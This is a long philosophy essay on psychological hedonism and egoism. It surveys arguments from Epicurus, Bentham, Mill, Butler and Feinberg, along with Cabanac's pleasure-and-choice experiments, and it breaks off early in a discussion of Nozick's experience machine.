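# Whether human values are organised around the self's pleasure and pain

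## What the claim says, and the distinctions it depends on

Psychological hedonism is the view that every ultimate human desire is for one's own pleasure or for freedom from one's own pain. Readers commonly find versions of it in Epicurus and Jeremy Bentham. It is one form of psychological egoism, the view that every ultimate desire is for some good of one's own, whether or not that good is pleasure. According to *Psychological Egoism* (Feinberg, 1978), the egoist view is common among ordinary people and was once almost universal among political economists, philosophers and psychologists. *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* (Moran, 2025) finds the idea that self-interest drives human life in both Eastern and Western traditions, often as an explanation of what keeps people from being good.

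Psychological hedonism and psychological egoism are claims about what people actually want. Ethical hedonism (only pleasure is good in itself) and ethical egoism (each person ought to pursue their own well-being) are claims about what is worth wanting or doing. A person can accept the psychological claims and reject the ethical ones, or the other way round.

A person desires something ultimately when they want it for its own sake, and instrumentally when they want it as a means to something else. For example, people usually want a thermometer only so they can take a temperature. Egoists don't deny that people often want others to be happy. They claim, as Feinberg sets it out, that people want this only as a means to their own happiness. Examples of kind acts therefore can't settle the dispute by themselves, because they don't show what the person ultimately wanted. On Feinberg's account,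 egoism is the doctrine that people can only put themselves first, not just that they usually do, so a single ultimate desire for someone else's good would refute it.

### Two questions

The view that human values are organised around the self's pleasure and pain combines two claims. The first is that each person ultimately wants only their own good. The second is that a person's good consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Someone can accept both claims, either one alone, or neither, so there are four positions.

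| | Good is only pleasure and the absence of pain | Good includes other things as well |
|---|---|---|
| **People ultimately want only their own good** | Psychological hedonism | Wider psychological egoism: one's own power, knowledge or standing also count |
| **People ultimately want others' good too** | Concern for everyone's pleasure and pain (no settled name) | Pluralism about motives |

Psychological egoism covers the whole top row, since a psychological hedonist is one kind of egoist. This explains the cumbersome name that Feinberg records for the top-left position, "psychological egoistic hedonism". Pluralism about motives is the view that people have several kinds of ultimate desire, some of them for things other than their own experience. Its strongest form belongs at the bottom right, where both halves of the original claim fail. A classical utilitarian's ideal citizen would fit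 the bottom-left position. The views in the left-hand column all hold that people ultimately want nothing except better valence for somebody, whether themselves or others. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it.

Suppose a parent sits up all night with a sick child. A hedonist would say that the parent cannot bear the crying, or dreads the guilt of going back to bed, and sits up to get rid of the feeling. An egoist of the wider kind may suppose that the parent wants to be a good mother or father, as a personal achievement, or wants a grown child's support in old age, and would want these things even if they brought no pleasure. If the bottom-left position is right, the parent wants the child's pain to stop for the child's own sake, but wants the child to live on only because of the good feelings that lie ahead. The pluralist can accept that there is some truth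 in all of these accounts, and adds that the parent may simply want the child to recover and grow up, and may also badly want sleep.

All four accounts fit what happens that night, but they differ over what would give the parent what he or she wants. Suppose a pill would calm the parent but do nothing for the child. If the parent wanted only to end his or her own distress, the pill would work as well as the child's recovery, provided the calm lasted. If the parent wanted the child to get better, the pill would not provide what he or she mainly wanted.

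The table assumes that every ultimate desire is for somebody's good, but some desires are for nobody's. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* points out, a person who wants an enemy's destruction for its own sake has a desire that is not egoistic and is hardly altruistic either. Feinberg thinks that people have sacrificed themselves to injure others as often as to help them. He credits Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop whose sermons supply most of the standard arguments against egoism, with first noticing that malice is unselfish. Butler wished that people were more selfish. A pluralist can accept malice, or a wish to see a theorem proved, as an ultimate desire, while an egoist has to show that both derive from a desire for one's own good. Refuting egoism would therefore not prove that people are kind.

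Its truth would not prove that they are nasty either. "Selfish" is a term of blame, and someone who cares ultimately about their own welfare need not deserve it. Looking after your teeth, for example, harms nobody. The word "altruism" is misleading too. Moran complains that it suggests radical self-sacrifice, which may well be rare, and so makes egoism look like the only realistic alternative. The bottom row requires only that some people sometimes want another person's convenience, pleasure or flourishing for its own sake, alongside the many things they want for themselves.

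### Whose desire it is, and what it is for

Whether an act is selfish depends on what its motive aims at. Feinberg uses this point to answer an argument that leads many people to egoism without any evidence: whatever I do, I do from my own desires, so I am always pursuing my own ends, so I am always after something for myself. He rejects the last step because it is a tautology that my motives are mine, and no fact about human nature follows from a tautology. The argument shows that every voluntary act comes from a motive of the agent's own, but not that the motive is selfish. If having a motive of one's own made an act selfish, an unselfish act would have to be one that the agent had no motive for doing.

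Broad (1930) made the same point before Feinberg, when expounding Butler in *Five Types of Ethical Theory*. We "confuse the ownership of an impulse with its object", he wrote. Sympathy belongs to the person who feels it, just as hunger does, though sympathy is directed at somebody else and hunger at a change in oneself. Broad went further than Butler by separating an impulse's object from its exciting cause, its collateral effects, and the satisfaction of achieving the object. Hunger's exciting cause is lack of food, its object is to eat, and its collateral effects include the taste of the meal. Pity's exciting cause is the sight of another person's distress, and its object is to relieve that distress. Its collateral effects include the sufferer's gratitude, and the person who pities feels a pleasant satisfaction if the help succeeds.

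The scheme distinguishes four things in the sickroom example. The child's fever gets the parent out of bed, and the object appears to be the child's comfort. The child's gratitude and the parent's ruined working day are collateral effects. The parent's relief towards morning is the satisfaction. Only the satisfaction has to occur in the parent, because the pleasure of satisfying an impulse is always felt by the person who has the impulse. The hedonist claims that this satisfaction, which is present whenever any desire succeeds, was the object all along.

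As Moran points out, that last move relies on an ambiguity in the word "satisfaction". A desire is satisfied, by definition, when the thing desired comes about, which need not involve any feeling, whereas a person is satisfied when he or she feels pleased. The two often go together, but some people win fame and find it empty, and others feel pleased because they wrongly believe they have got what they wanted. People also work for things they do not expect to live to see. Even if every success brought pleasure, that would not show that pleasure was the aim. Feinberg borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic but does not make the voyage in order to burn coal.

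*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that the idea of an impersonal desire, one whose object a person wants regardless of any personal relation it bears to them, is incoherent. Its reason is that if a person wants the object, then the object does bear a personal relation to them, as the thing that satisfies their desire. The object does bear that relation, but the relation is satisfaction in Moran's first, definitional sense. It holds between any person and anything that person wants, including the relief of a stranger or the ruin of a rival, so it cannot show that what people want is something for themselves.

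The same mistake is easy to make with the economic term "utility". In modern usage, a person's utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. If the parent would rather sit up than sleep, then u(sitting up) > u(sleeping), and the parent "maximises utility" by staying in the chair. The function represents the parent's preference, whatever the reason for it. A saint's preferences can be represented this way as well as a miser's, provided they are consistent. Bentham, by contrast, used "utility" to mean a tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. Someone who confuses the two senses will think economists have proved psychological hedonism, when they have only assumed that people's choices form an order.

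An egoist can defend the theory by defining "self-interested" as "doing what one most wants". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this version of the theory as trivial and compares two soldiers, one who sacrifices himself and one who acts to avoid being blown up. By this definition, both are equally selfish. No counterexample can then refute the theory, but it loses the contrast between selfish and unselfish action that made it interesting.

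These arguments refute what Moran calls conceptual egoism, the idea that a motive which is not self-interested makes no sense. They do not refute what he calls empirical egoism, the claim that people's motives do in fact turn out to be self-interested when one looks closely enough. Feinberg concedes that someone who points to the frequency of self-deception, and suspects that every apparently generous motive hides a wish for gratitude or self-esteem, has made no logical mistake. Such a person has a hypothesis about all human beings, and needs a good deal of evidence for it.

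### Four levels

Pleasure and pain could be central to human life in at least four ways, so we need to know which one we mean before looking for evidence of it.

Pleasure and pain could be central to what evolution selected for. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings presumably exist because they steered our ancestors towards food and mates and away from injury. But selection favours whatever leaves descendants, and that need not be creatures who care only about themselves. Broad (1971) argued that a society is more likely to flourish and persist if its members would make sacrifices for it and for smaller groups within it, though he also held that egoistic motives are extremely strong in everyone. He had no data for this claim about societies, but his argument is enough to show that we can't infer that people are selfish just because they evolved.

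Pleasure and pain could be central to what trains the brain. A reward signal is the quantity that a learning system uses to adjust its behaviour. The system need not feel this signal or aim at it. A program that learns chess from wins and losses has a reward signal but, as far as anyone knows, no pleasures. In the brain, the best-known candidate is a signal carried by dopamine. Egoists have long had a rough version of this idea. As Feinberg notes, they like to point out that parents teach children virtue through rewards and punishments. The Stanford Encyclopedia grants the egoist an even stronger story, in which infants begin with only self-regarding desires, learn that other things satisfy those desires, and eventually pursue the other things for their own sakes. Perhaps the parent in the sickroom learned to care in this way. The story still doesn't defend egoism, because the people in it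 end up ultimately wanting something besides their own good.

What a person aims at is another separate matter, and the truth of psychological hedonism depends on it. In the parent's case, it depends on what the parent wants at three in the morning, regardless of how the parent came to want it.

The last distinction concerns what a person endorses on reflection. The closest position in Moran's scheme is rational egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only what is good for themselves. This is a claim about reasons, and what people have reason to pursue can differ from what motivates them. Moran imagines Socrates agreeing that people relentlessly pursue their own pleasure, but lamenting it because they are wrong to think pleasure is the only thing worth having. Conversely, a rational egoist can accept that people act for others and attribute this to ordinary human irrationality.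 Motivation and reflective judgment can also differ within one person. A parent may want only to lie down at four o'clock, yet be sure, both then and afterwards, that staying up was what mattered.

A finding at one of these levels supports a conclusion at another only with a further argument connecting them. Even if researchers showed that felt pleasure had trained every human desire, the parent might still be aiming at the child's recovery. And if everyone did aim at pleasure, they might not stand by that aim after thinking about it.

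### Selfhood bias

Egoism is an all-or-nothing thesis, so a person can easily reject it and still suspect that people matter much more to themselves than others do. The extra weight that a person's values give to what happens to that person can be called "selfhood bias", though this is not an established term. Psychologists use "selfhood" differently. Chen and Critcher (2025), in *Self and Identity*, take it to mean the thoughts, feelings and behaviours that "arise from the awareness of self as object and agent", and a person can have this awareness without favouring themselves.

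A simple formula makes the difference from egoism plain. Suppose that goods and harms to different people fall on a common scale, which is a large assumption, and that a person ranks outcomes by

V = w × (own good) + (other person's good).

If w is 1, the person is impartial between the two. If w is 5, a harm to oneself weighs as much as a harm five times as great to the other. Egoism is the extreme case in which the second term disappears. Any finite w leaves some ultimate concern for the other person, so selfhood bias could be universal even if egoism is false. The weight may also vary with who the other person is. The parent in the sickroom may have a w well below 1 for the child and a very high one for a stranger's child. Selfhood bias, like egoism, is about whose good people want. The formula does not specify what that good consists of, so selfhood bias is compatible with either column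 of the table.

Selfhood bias differs from self-serving bias, which is a tendency to hold flattering beliefs about oneself, as when people credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on bad luck. A father shows self-serving bias if he sincerely remembers sitting up more nights than the mother did when he sat up fewer, a mistake that a diary could correct. He shows selfhood bias if he would rather she lost the sleep than he did. That preference need not involve any mistake, so a diary has no bearing on it. The two biases overlap in a version of the egoist picture that Moran describes, in which people suffer from an illusion that their own well-being has greater objective value than anyone else's. These people have a belief as well as a preference, and the belief could be false. But a person can give their own pain extra weight without believing that it matters more objectively.

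## The case that people ultimately seek their own pleasure

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, argued from the behaviour of newborns. As Cicero reports the argument in *On Ends*, every animal seeks pleasure and avoids pain as soon as it is born, before anyone could have taught or corrupted it. Epicurus thought adults follow the same guide with more foresight. They pass up a pleasure when it will bring more trouble, and put up with pain for the sake of a greater pleasure later. He was mainly interested in how to live, and he did not call himself a psychological hedonist. Epicurus Today's *Was Epicurus a Psychological Hedonist, an Ethical Hedonist, Both, or Neither?*, an article by modern admirers, attributes that label to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who was writing about Bentham.

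Bentham made the claim about everybody. He opened *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by declaring that nature had placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which both show us what we ought to do and determine what we shall do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that the book's first two sentences assert both ethical and psychological hedonism. Bentham also listed the features that make one pleasure count for more than another, including its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time.

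In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that people desire nothing except happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. He admitted that some people want money or virtue for its own sake, but replied that they learn to. A miser first wants money for what it will buy, then comes to associate it with those pleasures, until having money is itself part of what makes him happy. Mill also said that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact, and that anyone could confirm this by careful self-observation. These two claims are in tension, because if "desiring" and "finding pleasant" name the same thing, there seems to be nothing for observation to confirm. The appeal to observation was still important to his hedonism. *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered* (Feldblyum, 2024) takes Mill as a test case and argues that an empiricist theory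 of knowledge was one of the two foundations of classic hedonism.

Sigmund Freud gave the view its best-known modern name, the pleasure principle. He thought that the infant mind seeks immediate relief from the tension of its needs, and that growing up means learning to wait. The adult obeys what Freud called the reality principle, but this too ultimately aims at pleasure, though it is postponed and smaller but more secure. Freud later doubted that the pleasure principle covered everything. In *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920), he considered people who repeatedly relive distressing experiences, apparently with no pleasure to gain, and proposed that some tendencies in the mind are older than the search for pleasure and independent of it.

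### A formal statement

Bentham's list of features translates quite directly into a formula. A person who fits psychological hedonism gives each available action a score,

U(a) = E[ Σ γᵗ (pₜ − qₜ) | a ],

and picks the action with the highest one. Here a is an action and U(a) is its score. The letter t counts periods of time, starting at 0 for now, and the sign Σ means that the person adds up all the periods from now until the end of life. The amount of pleasure that the person will feel in period t is pₜ, and the amount of pain is qₜ. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks feelings the further off they are. E stands for expectation, an average over everything that might happen if the person does a, in which each possibility counts in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is.

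If we count only tonight and tomorrow, sitting up in the sickroom brings the parent 3 units of discomfort tonight and 4 units of relief tomorrow. Going to bed brings 2 units of comfort tonight, but the parent thinks there is an even chance that the child will get worse unattended, which would bring 8 units of guilt tomorrow, so the expected guilt is 4. With γ at 0.9, sitting up scores −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6 and going to bed scores 2 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6, so the parent sits up. With γ at 0.5, the scores are −1 and 0, and the parent goes to bed. The child's own pain is not in the sum, so it can affect the choice only by changing what the parent expects to feel.

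The theory concerns the pleasure a person expects, so a holiday that turns out badly is no evidence against it. The constant γ is harder to defend. Ainslie (2017) describes impulsiveness as a shift of preference from a better, later option to a poorer, earlier one as both get closer. A constant γ can't produce this shift, because it reduces the value of the later option relative to the earlier one by the same proportion however far away both are. A hedonist can replace γᵗ with a curve that falls steeply at first, such as 1/(1 + t). Suppose a person can have 10 units of pleasure on one day or 15 the day after. Ten days before the first option, the 15 units look better (1.25 against 0.91), but on the day itself the 10 units look better (10 against 7.5). This change is compatible with hedonism because it affects only how much weight future feelings get, and they are still the only thing that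 counts.

The formula also assumes that all pleasures and pains, from a hot bath to a bad conscience, fall on a single scale. Hedonists have an argument for this assumption, but what the argument supports depends on what they think pleasure does.

### Goal, thought or cause

Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, finds an ambiguity in Bentham's description of pleasure and pain as our masters. Bentham may have meant that people want things only because they believe getting them will bring pleasure. Garson calls this inferential hedonism, because people reason from a belief about pleasure to a desire for something else, and he thinks it is what philosophers usually mean by psychological hedonism. It is also the view expressed in the formula, where future pleasure is the goal.

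But pleasure could determine which desires people keep without being what they ultimately want. On the view Garson calls reinforcement hedonism, people can have ultimate desires for anything, including somebody else's welfare, though each desire lasts only because it goes together with the person's own pleasure. If that connection broke, the desire would soon disappear. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo had already developed a theory of motivation based on "reward events", occurrences in the brain's reward system that she connected with pleasure. She presented it in "The Reward Event and Motivation" (1990) and later in a book, *Contingent Creatures*.

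One can also hold that the present pleasure of imagining an outcome moves people to act, whatever they expect to feel later. Mill's wording suggests this view when he says that people desire a thing in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant. As Garson notes, someone can long for revenge and enjoy picturing it, while knowing that they would probably not enjoy the real thing. Garson himself uses the pleasure of imagining to explain how unfulfilled desires survive. A monk may want sex all his life without having any, because thinking about it keeps rewarding the desire.

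Pleasure could explain in three ways why a parent sits up with a sick child. A parent whose goal is future pleasure does it for the relief to come. A parent moved by present pleasure does it because the thought of the child asleep and cool is pleasant and the thought of leaving is not. A parent whose desires have been shaped by pleasure does it because they want the child to get well, and that desire has lasted because caring for the child has, on the whole, felt good. Only the first parent is a psychological hedonist as the term is used here. The other two may ultimately want the child's recovery. A wish to keep the pleasant thought going would not explain why the second parent sits up, since daydreaming in bed about a healthy child would serve that wish just as well.

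Garson still thinks the causal view counts as hedonism, since it makes every concern for others depend on how that concern affects the person's own feelings. That is a fair use of the word, but it means someone can accept one kind of hedonism and still be a pluralist about motives.

### The argument from learning

Epicurus's infants and Mill's miser belong to one argument, which runs as follows.

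1. Infants want only pleasure and relief from pain.
2. People come to want other things only when those things have gone together with pleasure or relief.
3. They stop wanting those things when the connection with pleasure ends.
4. So whatever people want, they ultimately want pleasure.

Animal experiments give some support to the middle steps. Garson describes one by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who let a rat drink sugar water and made it ill some hours later. When next offered the sugar water, the rat went for it as eagerly as before, but on tasting it felt sick at once and quickly lost interest. Dickinson's explanation is that animals like rats and people have two systems for controlling behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits tied to the body's needs, and the other of goals and beliefs about how to reach them. Goals can stop matching the body's needs. Pleasure and pain correct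 them by raising or lowering the value the animal puts on a goal when it experiences what it was pursuing.

Feelings of this kind depend closely on the state of the body. The physiologist Cabanac (1991) reviews studies in which people with a low body temperature found moderate heat on the skin pleasant and cold unpleasant, while people who were too hot reported the reverse. Once their temperature returned to normal, neither felt especially pleasant or unpleasant. Tastes that please a hungry person become indifferent or unpleasant after a meal. If people learn what to want from feelings like these, they will usually learn to want what is good for them at the time.

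But the conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Dickinson's rat may have wanted pleasure, expected some from sugar water, and learned that it was wrong. The experiment fits equally well with the rat wanting the sugar water itself until nausea ended that desire. Garson admits that the experiment does not favour his reinforcement hedonism over inferential hedonism, which he rejects on separate grounds. The claim about infants has the same weakness. A hungry baby enjoys milk, but it may want the milk itself rather than the pleasure. Butler objected that getting a thing would give no pleasure unless one already had an appetite for it.

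So the argument from learning is good evidence that pleasure helps to cause desires, but not that pleasure is what people ultimately desire, because the miser in Mill's own example comes to want money for its own sake.

### The argument from a common currency

People continually choose between things that have nothing obvious in common, such as warmth and rest, or avoiding pain and earning money. The ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in 1975 that an animal must have some way of comparing all its motives, because it has only one body and can't sleep and work at once. Cabanac proposed that it compares them by how much pleasure it would get from acting on each.

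1. A person can do only one thing at a time, and so has to rank motives of very different kinds.
2. Ranking them requires a common scale.
3. The scale is pleasure and displeasure, which add up like positive and negative numbers.
4. So people choose whatever gives the highest sum.

Adding up pleasures and pains explains why people do unpleasant things. If going out in the rain takes away 2 units of pleasure and seeing a friend adds 5, a person will go out in the rain to see a friend, but wouldn't go out in the rain for no other reason.

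Cabanac tested the idea by asking people to rate their pleasure in some sessions and letting them choose in others. In an experiment with Jacques LeBlanc, people in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a climatic chamber at 3 kilometres an hour. The experimenters first imposed 25 combinations of temperature (5 to 25°C) and slope (0 to 24 per cent), and the walkers rated the cold and the exercise separately. The two ratings were added to map each walker's pleasure. The experimenters then fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the walker set the other. One walker chose a slope of 23.5 per cent at 10°C and a temperature of 26°C on the flat. All of this walker's choices fell in the part of the map where the sum was positive. However, they also kept the body's heat in balance, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the walker was following pleasure or whether pleasure and choice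 both followed body temperature.

People also accept pain in exchange for money, which is not itself a bodily need. In *Money versus pain*, Cabanac (1986) paid ten healthy men to sit against a wall without a seat, which soon makes the thighs hurt. Each man did this six times, five times for a rate between 0.2 and 7.8125 French francs per 20 seconds and once for a lump sum. Each rate was two and a half times the one below. The men reported pain after 15 seconds on average, and it then grew steadily. They held out longer for more money, but the time rose only with the logarithm of the rate, so each two-and-a-half-fold increase in pay added about the same amount of time. The lowest such increase was 0.3 francs per 20 seconds, and the highest was 4.7. An earlier experiment with cold instead of pain gave the same kind of curve.

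These orderly trade-offs are weaker evidence about pleasure than they seem. Cabanac had the men rate their pain but not the pleasure of the money, and assumed that each man stood up when the pain outgrew that pleasure. A man who wanted the francs for his daughter's school fees could have produced the same curve. In *The price of pain*, Slimani, Rainville and Roy (2018) made similar offers, pairing electric shocks to the ankle with sums of up to five dollars, and described the common scale simply as "value". The first two steps of Cabanac's argument require only such a scale, but the third, that value is pleasure, needs separate evidence.

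He came closest to supplying it with a video game. Twelve people took part in three sessions each. In one session they played for an hour and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In another they sat without the game while the room cooled from 25°C to 7°C, and rated that. In the last they played in the cooling room and could leave whenever they liked. If people add up pleasures, each of them should have left when the displeasure of the cold, as rated in one session, cancelled the pleasure of the game, as rated in the other. They did so almost exactly, with a delay of about five minutes. The fitted line was

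actual stay = 0.993 × predicted stay + 5.29 minutes,

with a correlation of 0.977, so someone whose ratings predicted half an hour would typically stay about 35 minutes. Heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature did not predict when people left. Cabanac put the delay down to the time it takes to make up one's mind. It may have another source, since paid pain seems to hurt less when people accept it. According to *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception*, volunteers who took a reward along with a painful shock felt the shock as milder, and those who turned down both felt it as stronger, though only when the choice was a hard one. If cold works in the same way, it may have bothered people less while they were choosing to stay and play.

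Twelve people is a small group, but the correlation is high enough to be good evidence that felt pleasure and displeasure settle some choices between very different things. The choice of activities limits this evidence, because people play video games for fun and leave cold rooms because they are uncomfortable, and the participants' choices affected nobody else. Cabanac thought it legitimate to extend the result to all motivation "as a general law". When a referee objected that people go on diets and give up their own pleasure for relatives and friends, he answered that these were further cases of conflicting motives, but he had no ratings for any of them.

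People also may not have a stable scale for pleasure and pain. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* describes a study in which Ivo Vlaev, Ben Seymour and colleagues gave volunteers money, delivered an electric shock, and let them pay to avoid more. The amount people would pay depended heavily on how bad their recent shocks had been and how much cash they had to hand, but not on their overall wealth. A hedonist can plausibly reply that pleasure is itself relative to what one is used to, but that makes the scale much less like a currency, and ratings from one day may not predict choices on another.

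### Pleasure in the thought

In the video game experiment, a player who leaves when the cold outweighs the fun may be aiming at pleasure, or may just be responding to how things feel. Politics is a better test of which, because a voter's opinion about a distant country will hardly affect how the voter feels next year. Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007), in *Decision making*, had people read 50 policies, five on each of ten subjects such as abortion, immigration and North Korea, and rate how pleasant or unpleasant each was to read. The same people then chose one policy on each subject as if they were in government. Always choosing the policy that was most pleasant to read would give a score of 50, and choosing at random would give about 30. In the first experiment the average was 41.4. People who had to hurry scored 42.8 and people who took their time scored 40.0. In another experiment, people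 asked to choose the most rational policy scored 41.0, and people given no such instruction scored 43.2.

This favours the view that people choose according to how pleasant an idea is, but gives little support to the view that they calculate future pleasure. The order of cause and effect is uncertain, however. Someone who already wants a country to take in more refugees will be pleased to read a sentence proposing it, and that pleasure is a sign of the existing desire.

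### The argument from simplicity

Almost everyone agrees that people sometimes seek pleasure for its own sake. If that motive, combined with people's beliefs about what will please them, can explain everything they do, a theory should not add other ultimate motives that it doesn't need. Cabanac gave a biological version of the argument. An animal that maximises pleasure can deal with new situations, whereas one that relied on fixed responses would need an endless supply of them. He compared pleasure to the multiplication function in a calculator, which saves storing the answer to every possible sum.

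The comparison shows why a brain might use one scale for many goals, but not that it has only one goal. Garson, following Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, also objects to treating hedonism as the default that pluralists must disprove. Hedonism's simplicity depends partly on what one counts. A parent who wants the child well needs only that desire and some idea of how to nurse a fever. On the hedonist account, the parent needs a desire for pleasure and also a belief that the child's recovery will bring it. Sober and Wilson built an evolutionary argument on that extra belief, which gives parental care one more way to fail. Lemos (2004), in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, judged the evolutionary argument too weak as it stood, though he rejected hedonism on other grounds.

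Even the single motive may be less simple than it sounds. Cabanac quotes a question from 1894 about how anyone could compare the pleasure of cheese and beer with that of seeing a good *Hamlet*. If the two pleasures feel alike in some way, the hedonist has one motive. But if they share only the fact that people want them, "pleasure" just means whatever people want, and the hedonist has as many motives as the pluralist. At best, simplicity is a reason to try hedonism first. It favours the version in which future pleasure is the goal, since the other versions allow any number of kinds of ultimate desire.

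### Could anything count against it?

Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, thinks that psychological hedonists' bolder claims are most naturally read as empirical psychology. Read that way, each version rules out some possible findings, so evidence could refute it. Critics often say that no evidence could refute psychological hedonism, because a hedonist can find a pleasure somewhere in whatever a person does. This criticism is fair against anyone who infers the pleasure from the act.

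| Version | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Future pleasure is the goal | Someone chooses an option while expecting to feel worse than they would with another |
| Present pleasure in the thought moves people | Someone chooses the option that they find less pleasant to think about |
| Pleasure shaped the desire and keeps it going | A desire lasts although neither getting its object nor imagining it brings any pleasure |

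These tests require a measure of pleasure that is independent of choice. Cabanac recognised this for people and had them rate their feelings directly, but he measured animals' pleasure by what they chose. In one experiment, rats with ordinary food in a warm shelter would run 16 metres through air at −15°C, sometimes getting frostbite, to eat something tastier. Cabanac thought the rats were weighing the pleasure of the food against the displeasure of the cold. Perhaps they were, but the experiment could not have shown otherwise, because choice was its only measure of pleasure.

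Unconscious motives make hedonism harder to test, but not impossible. A hedonist may say that a parent who stays awake at a child's bedside expects terrible guilt otherwise and won't admit it. In that case, a parent who was sure that a calming pill would permanently prevent the guilt should be willing to take it and go to sleep. A hedonist who accepts this prediction has a theory that could turn out false.

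Garson thinks that to refute inferential hedonism decisively, one would have to find a person who wants something while expecting no pleasure from it, and he knows of no well-documented case. Some patients with Parkinson's disease come close. They take their medication compulsively, although they don't greatly enjoy it and may know that they don't. But weaker evidence would be enough to refute the claim that people choose the option with the highest expected pleasure. Anyone who knowingly takes the less pleasant of two options is a counterexample, even if they expect to enjoy it a little.

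The political questionnaires contain some evidence against the view that people simply choose what they find pleasant to think about. Nobody in the three experiments scored 50, and people sometimes chose policies that they had found clearly unpleasant to read. Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac use this to answer the complaint that their method is circular, since everyone would have scored 50 if choosing and liking were the same by definition. The answer works, but it also means that pleasure doesn't fully explain people's choices. The two researchers accept that something else must enter into these decisions, and they suspect that it is reason.

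The causal version could be false whatever people choose. Garson points out that a single process in the brain might both produce pleasure and strengthen desires, in which case pleasure would accompany the learning without causing it. Some researchers believe that dopamine works this way, and evidence that liking and wanting can occur separately in the brain makes the possibility a serious one. Garson considers the question open. He also concedes that he has no argument that pleasure is the only thing that sustains ultimate desires. Most pluralists could accept the weaker claim that pleasure is one of the things that sust
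ain them.

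## The case that people ultimately want many things

A pluralist only needs to show that some people ultimately want something besides their own pleasure. Butler tried to show this in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons*. He argued that people could not enjoy eating food more than "swallowing a stone" unless they had an appetite for food and none for stones. The appetite has to exist before the pleasure can, so Butler concluded that the appetite is for the food itself.

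### Butler's stone

The philosopher Elliott Sober, who nicknamed this argument Butler's stone, thinks it fails. Sober (1992) objects that Butler's premises are about what people want, while hedonism is about why they want it. Suppose a clerk wants a promotion only because she expects to enjoy it. She gets it and is pleased, and she would not have been pleased if she hadn't wanted it. Her desire came before her pleasure, as Butler says, but her expectation of pleasure came before her desire, and she wanted the promotion only as a means to that pleasure. Sober repeated the objection with David Sloan Wilson in *Unto Others* (1998).

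Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, looks for a way to rescue the argument. He considers an attempt by the Scottish judge Lord Kames, who argued in 1751 that if a kind deed pleases only people who already want to do it, nobody can expect pleasure from the deed until they want to do it. The expectation would then come too late to cause the desire. Tilley answers that people can expect pleasure from something they don't yet want, because a friend recommends it or it resembles things they have enjoyed. He then tries a weaker version, in which people lack strong evidence that a thing will please them until they want it. That also fails, because a long run of similar pleasures is strong evidence.

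Some philosophers think Butler was attacking a cruder view, on which wanting a new watch simply is wanting the pleasure of owning one. Tilley calls this reductive hedonism. Butler's premise that people desire "external things" contradicts it, but a reductive hedonist would never grant the premise. They would reply that people who say they want a watch are speaking loosely about a desire for pleasure. Butler's argument may persuade someone who hasn't made up their mind, but it begs the question against a reductive hedonist.

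The remaining part of the argument is a good reply to a common reason for believing hedonism, which is that people normally feel pleasure when they get what they want. If Butler's premise is true, at least many of these pleasures are better explained by people getting something they wanted, whatever made them want it, than by their having wanted pleasure from the start and being good at predicting what would provide it. As Tilley says, this explanation is neutral about whether the original desire was selfish. Butler therefore removes a piece of evidence for hedonism but doesn't provide any evidence against it.

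A reviewer of Tilley's article suggested that the argument might be stronger as an inference to the best explanation. Tilley does not develop the idea, but it might go like this. A cool breeze pleases people whether or not they wanted one. News that a child has recovered delights the child's parents but leaves most other people unmoved. The pluralist explains the difference by saying that the parents care about the child. A hedonist who denies that they ultimately care has to explain why the news pleases them so much, perhaps by past association or by an inborn response like the taste for sugar. Neither explanation is absurd, and choosing between them takes evidence that Butler did not have.

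### The paradox of hedonism

John Stuart Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that the only happy people are those who "have their minds fixed on some object other than their own happiness". Henry Sidgwick called this difficulty the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). A guest who keeps checking whether she is enjoying the party will probably enjoy it less than one who starts talking to someone.

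The paradox of hedonism shows only that pursuing pleasure directly often works badly, though critics sometimes treat it as a refutation of hedonism. People can want something and pursue it in the wrong way, like an insomniac who is kept awake by trying to sleep. Sidgwick denied that the pursuit of pleasure had to be futile. He thought a sensible egoist would keep the aim partly out of sight, much as a tennis player who wants to win watches the ball and forgets the score.

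The paradox of hedonism supports pluralism more strongly if people escape it by coming to want other things for their own sake. Someone who takes up gardening to cheer herself up may come to care about the garden itself, and so have an ultimate desire for something besides pleasure. But she may still be gardening for pleasure and have only stopped thinking about that reason. To find out which, one would have to offer her the pleasure without the garden.

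### The experience machine

Robert Nozick imagined offering people a machine that could give them any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved, and make these feel exactly like the real thing. The offer first appeared in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in a passage that anthologies reprint as *The Experience Machine*. In that version, people choose two years of experiences at a time. In *The Examined Life* (1989), they plug in for life and don't remember having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines, and everybody else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others.

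Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. That argument requires a step from what people want to what is good for them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats as an inference to the best explanation. The argument against psychological hedonism does not need this step, because psychological hedonism is a claim about what people want.

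1. A person who ultimately wanted only pleasure would choose the life that he or she expected to be most pleasant.
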